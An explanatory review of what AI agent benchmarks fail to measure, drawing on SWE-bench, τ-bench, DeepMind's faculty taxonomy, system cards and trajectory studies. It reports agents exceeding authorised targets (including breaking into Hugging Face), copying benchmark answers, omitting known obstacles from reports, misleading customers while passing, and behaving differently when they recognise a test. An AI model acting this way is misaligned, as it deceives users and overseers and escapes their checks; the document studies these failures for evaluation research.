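# What agent benchmarks leave out: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition

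## What do agent benchmarks measure, and what are the four faculties?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a code editor, a web search or a company's order system, and reading the results. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare agents. Most well-known ones are task-completion benchmarks, in which the agent works until it stops and a program then checks whether it left a database or a body of code in the right state. That score omits much that an employer would want to know about a human colleague, such as whether they can tell when a task is beyond them, notice when something has changed, learn as they work and understand what a client wants. Psychologists call these abilities metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

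A language model on its own only produces text. Other software, which developers call the harness, has to give it instructions, carry out its tool calls, return the results and repeat the cycle. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is therefore testing the harness and the model together. The harness can make a large difference to the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one.

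A trajectory is the full record of one run. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) represents it as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ). Each a is an action by the agent, such as a tool call, and each o is an observation, such as a file, an error message or a reply from the user. The agent's final report can be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells the customer that a flight is booked, and the success check looks for the reservation in the database.

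### A coding task, from bug report to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for coding benchmarks with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only those that were accepted, fixed a reported problem, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

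One task that OpenAI presents as a good example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives that report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix, but not the tests. It might search for the function, reproduce the crash, read the surrounding code, edit a few lines and stop.

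The evaluation software then applies the edit and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here it includes a one-line check that `kernS` turns the same input into the expression 2x/(x−1). The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it catches edits that repair `kernS` but break something else. The agent gets the point if every test passes, whether it traced the cause and checked its work or guessed a fix and stopped.

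Hidden tests can still catch a fair number of mistakes. In another case from Jimenez and colleagues, a model had to repair how Sphinx, a documentation tool, formats one heading when a certain setting is on. The model edited the right function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on, which is arguably a lapse of attention. The hidden tests caught the mistake because one of them ran with the setting off.

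Scores on these benchmarks have risen fast enough to make them obsolete. In 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped reporting this score because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and models could recite some of the solutions from training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

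*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a harder set of 100 tasks written by practising engineers. It gives partial credit, and the top scores are 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 63.7% (GPT-6 Astra). Most of the grading still consists of running the finished code. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model, and the step count had little relation to the score, so readers can tell little from a score about the kind of run that produced it.

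### A customer-service task

Customer service tasks add a customer, who knows things the agent has to find out. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see.

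In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her script has her choose whichever option saves her more and ask for both amounts. It also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has to find the order, look up the cheaper versions, work out that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, tell her both amounts and carry out the return.

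The score is a product, r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one that single return would produce, with the refund on the right card and no other changes. r_output is 1 if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in the agent's messages to Mei Davis. Such a simple comparison works only because Yao and colleagues rewrote each script until it allowed only one possible outcome. They also acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be sufficient for success. For example, an agent that issues the return without asking her to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but still scores 1.

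Since a model's output varies from run to run, one success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. An agent that succeeds three times in four on every task has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

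Later benchmarks have mostly kept this design. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated customer tools as well, so that the agent may have to talk someone through switching off airplane mode. They list five possible checks:

- a comparison of databases
- assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service
- statements about the conversation, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause
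- a search for required information in the agent's replies
- a search for required actions in the trajectory

The new telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state. Sierra, the company behind the series, added voice conversations and searches through company documents in March 2026. The business workflows in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) again have an expected database state, hidden from both the agent and the simulated user.

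### Ten faculties, and the four at issue

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026), provides terms for what these checks leave out. They wanted a way to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match the full range of human cognition. They divide cognition into ten faculties, or broad abilities. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs, including actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several faculties at once.

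The taxonomy defines a faculty by what a system accomplishes and leaves open how, so an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them back an hour later is remembering, whatever happens inside the model. Burnell and colleagues therefore prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this can be awkward, because with web search a test of memory for historical events can become a test of searching. They also call the taxonomy a starting point. They hypothesize that its ten faculties are the ones that matter, and researchers still have to show how a weakness in any one of them affects real work. They see large gaps in existing tests in four areas, and propose to fill them by comparing systems with people on targeted tasks.

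Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. This knowledge covers the system's limits, how it learns, what it has in memory and how it tends to behave. Monitoring happens during the work and includes estimating how likely an answer or action is to be right (confidence calibration), noticing errors, and judging how well something has been learned or where a piece of information came from. Control means using this knowledge and monitoring to correct errors or choose a better way of learning. A system that monitors well can still fail at control. For example, an agent may rate its fix as likely to fail but submit it anyway.

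Attention is the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular stimuli, information or thoughts. (The word also names a mechanism inside language models, which is a separate matter.) Burnell and colleagues split it three ways:

- Capacity is how much a system can focus on at once.
- Selective attention serves the current goal. It involves keeping focus over time, ignoring distractions and shifting focus deliberately.
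- Stimulus-driven attention runs the other way, when something new or changed in the environment draws the focus to itself.

An agent that concentrates hard on its goal may miss a warning in the tool output, but one that reacts to everything may never finish its task.

Learning is the acquisition of new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction, and it comes in six kinds. Concept formation means grouping things into categories by their key features, and associative learning means recognising which things occur together. Reinforcement learning works from the consequences of actions, observational learning from watching others, and procedural learning from practice. Language learning includes programming languages and the conventions of new tools. Memory is a separate faculty, so a system that takes in a correction and later loses it has failed at memory rather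 than learning. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or within a single session, and argue that a robust system should also retain what it learns.

Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. It includes social perception, which is reading cues such as tone of voice, and theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe, want, feel and intend. It also includes social skills, which involve acting on social norms. The taxonomy lists cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion among these skills.

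These definitions come from research on people. For each faculty, the table below describes what an evaluator could look for in an agent's trajectory and gives an invented example of failure.

| Faculty | Behaviour to look for | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (monitoring and control) | Stops when stuck: after repeated failures it changes method or reports that it cannot finish | Tries the same repair nine times, then reports success |
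| Attention (stimulus-driven) | Notices that a file has changed since it last read it | Saves its old copy over a colleague's new edit |
| Learning (reinforcement) | Does not repeat an error: once a tool has rejected a date format, it uses another | Sends the rejected format again forty steps later |
| Social cognition (theory of mind) | Reads a vague request correctly, or asks what it means | Told to "clean up" a folder of photographs, deletes those the owner wanted sorted |

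Some developers already look for such things. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google suggests checking whether an agent asks a clarifying question when a request is underspecified, or missing something needed to carry it out correctly. Google also suggests checking whether the agent runs the validator on a build file before declaring the job complete.

Real runs don't always fit neatly into these rows. Upreti and colleagues describe a coding agent asked to fix one failing test. It finds a faulty comparison, corrects it, re-runs the test and sees a different failure. While dealing with that, it overwrites part of its own correction and puts the original bug back. It doesn't run the test again before reporting that it has fixed it. An end-to-end score would record only that the task failed, and a reviewer who looked at each call separately might find every one reasonable. The diagnosis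 is debatable even with the whole trajectory in view. Upreti and colleagues use their own five-part scheme and trace the failure to memory, planning and control flow. Under DeepMind's definitions, the unchecked report looks like poor error monitoring, which falls under metacognition.

Executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, further blur the boundaries between the faculties. The main ones are planning, inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or ways of thinking). Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often count selective attention as an executive function, and sometimes metacognitive control too. Stopping when stuck plausibly needs monitoring to notice that nothing is improving, inhibition to hold back another attempt, and flexibility to think of something else. *Measuring progress toward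 AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind's public announcement of the work, names executive functions as a fifth area where the evaluation gap is largest. The overlap matters little as long as nobody treats scores on the different faculties as independent.

### Ability and propensity

All ten faculties are abilities, or things a system can do. Burnell and colleagues distinguish them from propensities, or what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how it communicates with people. A single run usually reflects both. The agent that deleted the photographs may have been unable to tell that "clean up" had two readings, or it may have been able to tell but been disposed to proceed without asking. The list of actions would look the same either way.

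One way to separate ability from propensity is to rerun the task with an added instruction to ask whenever a request is unclear. If the agent now asks about unclear requests but not clear ones, it probably already had the ability but lacked the propensity to use it. If it still guesses, it is more likely to lack the ability, though it may have ignored the instruction. Instructions are part of the harness, so a developer can sometimes change a propensity without changing the model, and two products that share a model may behave quite differently.

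Developers do not want a system to have a strong propensity to use some of its abilities. Burnell and colleagues mark deception and persuasion as potentially harmful, depending on the context. A system may need to understand deception well enough to spot a fraudulent customer, but a high score on that ability does not show whether the system will deceive anyone itself.

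## Which faculties do current benchmarks leave out?

DeepMind's claim that benchmarks neglect metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition is based on a single sentence, in which Burnell and colleagues give the four as examples of "large coverage gaps". By contrast, they think useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, and they cite a few. They did not survey the field or count what is missing.

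They also count a gap as filled only by tests that isolate one faculty, that developers have had no chance to train on, and that an outside party has audited. Many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. A faculty could therefore have a dozen published tests and still count as a gap. Readers who only want to know whether a test of calibration exists will find the claim of a gap too strong.

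Two other teams have tried to count, one looking at the benchmarks that developers publish when they launch a model and the other at benchmarks built for agents.

### Thirty-seven launch benchmarks

A model that can write a complicated program may fail at something a novice would get right. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, think this happens because models improve where training data and tests are plentiful. Some mental work, such as noticing that a plan is failing, leaves little trace in the text and images people put online. They call such work "cognitive dark matter", and their examples include metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, and social and common-sense reasoning.

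As an example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already imported, but it kept to its failing approach despite repeated feedback from the researchers. They expect newer models to avoid this particular fault.

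To see whether developers test for such failures, they collected every benchmark in the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 37 in all. They then sorted these using a scheme by Liu and colleagues, which divides cognitive functions into three tiers:

- High capability: functions that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language and recognising faces.
- Partial progress: functions such as planning, working memory and attention.
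- Rarely explored: functions such as cognitive flexibility, theory of mind, self-reflection and lifelong learning.

Each benchmark was placed in the least explored tier it reached. Nearly all were in "partial progress". Only two clearly reached "rarely explored": ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover, and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

The count is low even though the sorting rule requires a benchmark to involve only one rarely explored function. The two exceptions also get too much credit under this rule. τ²-bench qualifies because cooperating with a customer takes theory of mind, but the score in its telecom tasks depends only on whether the phone ends up in the right state.

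The method has weak points. GPT-5.2 did the sorting, and although Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times, that only shows how consistent the model was. It could misread a benchmark the same way every time, and they report no comparison with human raters. The tiers describe how far AI has progressed on each function, not how well anyone tests it. Some of the "rarely explored" functions, such as touch and the regulation of the body's automatic processes, are irrelevant to a coding agent.

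Mineault and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the missing functions matter on long tasks. It comes from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Let t₅₀ be the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and t₈₀ the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of success would fall exponentially with length, and

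t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

An agent that catches and repairs its mistakes does better than this on long tasks, so its ratio is lower. The ratio for leading models has stayed at about 0.2 since GPT-4, while t₅₀ has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio for people is about 0.04. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved mostly by making fewer mistakes per step, and have not become much better at recovering from them.

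That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the ratio which faculty is missing. The ratio also falls when a task set includes both easy and hard tasks, or when a group includes both experts and beginners, even if nobody recovers from anything.

### Fifteen agent benchmarks and six decisions

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, start from the decisions an agent has to make as it works. They name six. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear old files from a shared drive:

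- Act, if the task is clear, authorised and safe. The manager has named a folder and a cut-off date.
- Ask, if the request leaves out something that matters. "Old" could mean one year or ten.
- Refuse, if the action is harmful or beyond the agent's authority. The folder belongs to another department.
- Stop, if the task is finished or impossible, or if more work would be redundant or unsafe.
- Confirm, if the task is feasible but sensitive or irreversible. The drive has no recycle bin.
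- Recover, if the run has already gone wrong. The agent has moved the wrong folder and should put it back before it does anything else.

An agent can also overdo most of these, for example by asking needless questions or refusing harmless requests. Stopping and recovering depend heavily on metacognition, since the agent has to notice how the work is going. Asking also takes some social cognition. Refusing and confirming seem to depend more on propensity, because an agent may know that a deletion is permanent and go ahead anyway.

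Mazaheri and Mazaheri then scored 15 benchmarks on six axes. A benchmark gets 0 if it does not test a behaviour, 1 if its tasks may call for the behaviour but do not isolate it, and 2 if it scores or labels the behaviour directly. Nine benchmarks got a 2 for tool execution, four for security, three for diagnosing where a trajectory went wrong, two for control decisions (the six above), one for memory and state, and none for efficiency. SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding tasks, got a 1 for control decisions. An agent may well face an ambiguous bug report in these tasks, but the score does not depend on whether the agent asks about it.

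These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the 15 benchmarks that Mazaheri and Mazaheri list in their text are not the same 15 that appear in their scoring matrix. The matrix omits three of the listed benchmarks and includes three others: MCPSecBench and MCPTox, which test security, and ATBench, which tests the safety of long trajectories. All three additions have a 2 for tool execution, so they make up a third of the nine benchmarks with that score.

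Mazaheri and Mazaheri leave out some important benchmarks. Their finding that no benchmark measures efficiency well depends on omitting OSWorld-Human, which they cite themselves. OSWorld-Human compares an agent's steps on computer tasks with the fewest a person would need. Under its stricter scoring, the best agent's result fell from 42.5% to 17.4%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also omit *Ask or Assume?*, which tests whether coding agents ask about underspecified requests.

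The audit also scores all six control decisions on one axis, so a benchmark can get a 2 without covering each of them. τ-bench, the earlier customer-service benchmark, has a 2, yet an agent can skip a required confirmation and still get full marks. ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in a changing environment, is the only other benchmark with a 2, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that it is not mainly a test of stopping, recovering or refusing. If anything, their audit overstates how well benchmarks cover these decisions.

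### Where the accounts disagree

The sources disagree most clearly about attention. Burnell and colleagues call it a gap, while Mineault and colleagues place it under "partial progress", the tier that launch benchmarks mostly test. Both could be right, since AI systems can make progress on attention without anyone having a good test of it. The 37-benchmark survey doesn't show whether any of the benchmarks measures attention, because its published result is a count by tier. The "partial progress" tier contains 16 functions, and a benchmark that tests only planning would be counted there.

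The other faculties also span more than one tier. Within metacognition, self-reflection is "rarely explored", but adaptive error correction counts as "partial progress". Lifelong learning and motor skill learning are split between the same two tiers.

In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) review the literature and identify a different set of five weak areas: keeping track of a state over time, pursuing goals, self-monitoring and control, interacting with an environment, and learning and adaptation. None of the five is named for attention or social cognition, although they describe poor control of attention as a reason why systems overlook important information. They write mainly about what AI systems cannot do, whereas Burnell and colleagues describe what tests do not measure. Existing tests may therefore already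 measure some of the five weak areas quite well.

The case that current benchmarks leave out a faculty is strongest for metacognition and learning, which appear in some form in all three lists. Social cognition appears in two. The claim that attention lacks good tests rests mainly on one sentence from DeepMind. *AgentAtlas* adds support only for the part of metacognition that concerns stopping, asking and recovering, and it has no axis for attention, learning or social cognition.

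### What developers report at launch

Mineault and colleagues' survey covers models that are now about a year old, and both counts leave out most of the conduct tests that developers run themselves. The launch documents from autumn 2026 provide more recent evidence.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with four others on 14 benchmarks, ranging from coding and cybersecurity to robotics and reading charts. None specifically tests clarification, calibration, overreach (going beyond what the user authorised) or learning on the job. The same is true of the seven benchmarks on which Anthropic gives a score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work" and flags results that do not reproduce, but it gives no scores for these claims about metacognition.

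OpenAI's announcements have a similar emphasis. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional outputs, computer use, code and cybersecurity, followed by one on safety and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, highlights a 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost.

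OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the earlier model, includes two exceptions. One is ARC-AGI-3, a headline benchmark that tests whether a system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment. The other is a test of overreach, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI presents this as one way it tests improvements in behaviour and in understanding what users intend. The result is better evidence of improved behaviour, since a model can stay within its limits without understanding what the user wanted.

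Most tests of conduct are in the system card, a report on a model's safety and abilities that developers publish when they announce the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests on respecting warnings, deception in coding, a broken search tool and behaviour in realistic work environments. No heading in its chapters on safety and alignment mentions clarifying questions, calibration or learning, though such a test could appear under another name.

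In the next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the heading "Blocker Deception" replaces "Coding Deception". It appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). This may be a new test or a new name for the old one. Either way, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding from the card's opening summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra thus got better at professional workflows but worse at telling people about problems, and anyone who read only the benchmark scores would have seen just the improvement.

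Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 also covers Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections of the card on impossible tasks, honesty and behaviour during pilot use. One of the card's findings about calibration comes from a biological risk exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and gave the example that it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This is a useful observation about metacognition in realistic work, but the exercise was not designed to test metacognition.

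Anthropic tests some related abilities more directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one component of honesty. It defines calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The card has separate tests for made-up facts and for false claims about the input. These tests probably measure the honesty of single answers better than they measure whether an agent can tell, during a long job, that the work is going badly.

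Developers also know about some problems that they don't score in their headline tables. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done and for when its caution builds up. Both problems involve an agent's judgment about when to stop, ask or carry on.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's scoring process found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A good result on overreach could therefore partly reflect how the model acts when it thinks someone is checking. The problem is probably smaller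 for tests of pure ability, because a model that tries harder when observed still has to be able to do the task.

The gap has narrowed somewhat for overreach and learning. A launch announcement now includes a figure for overreach, and ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning, has become a headline benchmark. System cards discuss honest reporting at length. Headline results still leave out attention, as well as clarification and calibration over a long task. The table lists the tests from these audits and launch documents, along with what they leave out.

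| Faculty | Existing tests | What these tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Impossible tasks, unreported obstacles and hallucinations, in system cards | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate during a long task, and whether it stops at the right moment |
| Attention | OpenAI's test of respecting warnings, which it groups with obeying restrictions | Whether an agent notices a relevant change that nobody has flagged, and keeps its focus for hours |
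| Learning | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | Whether an agent learns from corrections in ordinary work and still applies them in the next session |
| Social cognition | τ²-bench for cooperation with a user, *Ask or Assume?* for underspecified coding requests | Whether an agent can infer what a particular person meant when several readings are reasonable |

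## How can an agent complete the task and still fail?

A task-completion score depends only on the final state of the agent's environment. Two runs that end in the same state therefore get the same score, however differently the agents worked.

A lapse of attention or judgement can lower an agent's score only if the task gives the lapse a chance to occur, the lapse changes the final state, and the benchmark checks the part that changed. Lapses may add up over a long task until they affect the result, so some researchers think long tasks test such faculties well enough.

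Benchmark builders often have good reason to ignore the path an agent took. A check of the final state catches false reports of success and leaves the agent free to choose its own route. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* warns against tests that prescribe an order of tool calls. In its example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and an agent can do the job properly even if it skips a needless lookup or reads the support ticket first. A final-state check is good evidence of whether the work got done, but much weaker evidence about the agent's judgement.

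### No occasion to ask

An agent with complete instructions never has to notice that something is missing. Yao and colleagues made this complaint about earlier agent benchmarks, which typically gave the agent all the information at the start and nobody to talk to. Cleaning up a benchmark can make the problem worse. To produce the Verified subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI removed tasks whose descriptions reviewers found too vague. That makes sense for a test of coding, but it also removes many of the cases in which a good engineer would ask a question.

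Simulated users only partly solve this. In Microsoft's hotel task, the guest gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. But the agent can hardly proceed without it, so it will probably ask even if it is bad at noticing missing information. The harder case is when the agent could fill the gap with a plausible guess. HiL-Bench, which tests when agents ask for help, concentrates on such cases.

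*Ask or Assume?* uses underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Fully specified tasks would have given an agent nothing useful to ask. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that a setup which asks questions when it is uncertain solved 69.4% of the underspecified tasks, while the comparison setup solved 61.2%. The asking setup also divides the work among several agents, so the questions may not account for the whole gain.

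### Passing by luck

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often coding agents pass after working badly. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all in the same harness, and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 1,136 passing runs to examine.

Their software first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploration at first but as verification once the agent has edited that file. The software then merges several passing runs of the same task into a branching map of known solutions, leaving out the run it is about to score. Finally, it scores that run out of 100. Half the score depends on how much of the closest known solution the run covers and how coherent its sequence of steps is. Backtracking and blind retries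 lower coherence. Most of the rest depends on whether the run includes the same stages as the known solution, in a similar order.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores 70 or more, Solid from 47 to 70, and a Lucky Pass below 47. By this measure 20.2% of the passes were Ideal, 69.1% Solid and 10.7% Lucky. They sorted the 122 Lucky Passes into five groups:

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
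|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent made repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix passed because the tests had gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a short fix and never checked it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent took an unusual approach that was also correct |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered for a very long time before finishing |

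Only some of these lucky passes are good evidence of a missing faculty. The 41 partial fixes mainly reflect a fault in the tests. The 15 unusual but valid solutions arguably shouldn't count as lucky, and Microsoft's warning against grading the path is about solutions like these. The other three groups look more like weak metacognitive control, since the agents kept retrying without a plan, skipped a check or didn't know when to stop exploring. These three groups make up 66 runs, or 5.8% of all passes.

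The cut-off of 47 is also debatable. Sahoo and colleagues chose it because it best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a pass that looks like a failure. Several people checked the labels on individual steps, with very high agreement, but that doesn't show that the runs below the cut-off were lucky. A more direct test would check whether an agent that gets a Lucky Pass is less likely to pass the same task again. The method could also miss bad habits that many agents share, because it doesn't count steps in the map of known solutions as waste.

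Models still differed widely in how many of their passes were Lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its runs, and only 0.5% of those passes were Lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%, of which 18.7% were Lucky, and it produced an unusually large share of the minimal, unverified fixes. Comparing only pass rates would reveal a gap of about ten points but not the difference in how the two models reached their passes.

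### Breaking the rules on the way

Customer-service agents can reach the right database state and mislead the customer on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each τ-bench task. GPT-5 then acted as a judge and read every transcript alongside the company's policy. It checked whether the agent:

- followed the policy
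- described the policy correctly
- did what it said it had done
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- respected what the user wanted
- answered the user's questions

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but fails any of these checks. Corrupt successes made up 27% to 78% of all successes, depending on the model and domain. In the retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi (68% against 61%), but when corrupt successes were excluded, Kimi's rate was higher than Mistral's (27% against 16%).

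The judge is also one of the models being tested, so its verdicts need checking. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This review could catch violations the judge flagged wrongly, but not those it missed in the remaining successes. The bigger concern is that all violations count equally, so an agent that words a refund rule badly fails just like one that gives an unauthorised refund.

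Relatively few of these violations concern social cognition. In the airline tasks, ignoring the user's wishes or questions accounted for 11% of GPT-5's violations, 6% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. Most of the others concerned the policy or data accuracy. The study is better evidence that final-state checks miss a lot than that they miss these four faculties in particular.

### Passing by doing nothing

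Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask for a ticket change that the airline's rules forbid. The agent should look up the booking, understand the rule and decline. This leaves the database unchanged, but so does returning an empty response.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the do-nothing agent.

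An agent that understands nothing passes more than a third of the airline tasks. On those tasks, the database comparison can't be the rigorous test of whether the agent understood the task and took the right actions that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes. An agent that is unable to act gets the same credit as one that knows when to decline.

This also makes middling scores hard to interpret. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large project that runs many agents in a standard harness, GPT-5 scored 30% on the airline tasks, below the do-nothing agent. Cao and colleagues got 60% with the same model in a different setup. Neither score shows how many passes came from tasks that required no action.

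Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark must meet two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and the do-nothing passes violate this. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success, and a partial fix that passes weak tests violates this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The worst case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs, where an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

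### Damage that the score leaves out

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, then used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Others searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, where they could find the answers, instead of working on the problem.

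An agent that copies the right answer gets full marks, because the benchmark checks only the answer. An agent that charges the wrong credit card should fail a τ-bench run, since payments are part of the database, but it gets the same zero as a cautious agent that booked nothing and apologised. A customer would care a great deal about the difference. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore loses information about failures as well as successes.

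Reading logs can also reveal faults in the test. After paying for their τ-bench runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that one of the harnesses they had used contained leaked data, and they threw out its results.

### One average, very different agents

An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both average 50%. The chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, called pass^4, is 50% for the first agent and about 6% for the second.

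Real agents also differ in this way. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that on the overall τ-bench leaderboard in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, a pass^1 of 0.70. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, came third on that measure but had the best pass^4, at 0.56. On the retail tasks, even Qwen3.5 fell from a pass^1 of 0.84 to a pass^4 of 0.60. Turning on reasoning for GPT-5.2, which makes the model work through a problem before acting, raised its retail pass^1 by 14 points and its pass^4 by 23, so reasoning seems to have helped more with consistency than with getting a single attempt right.

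Excluding corrupt successes, in which the agent completes the task but commits a violation, lowers scores further. Cao and colleagues measured a retail pass^4 of 0.58 for GPT-5, which fell to 0.24 when they also required all four runs to be free of violations.

Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, though none of the models belongs to the generation released in autumn 2026. GPT-5.4 had the best average, at 65.4%. It passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once and 25.3% all 20 times.

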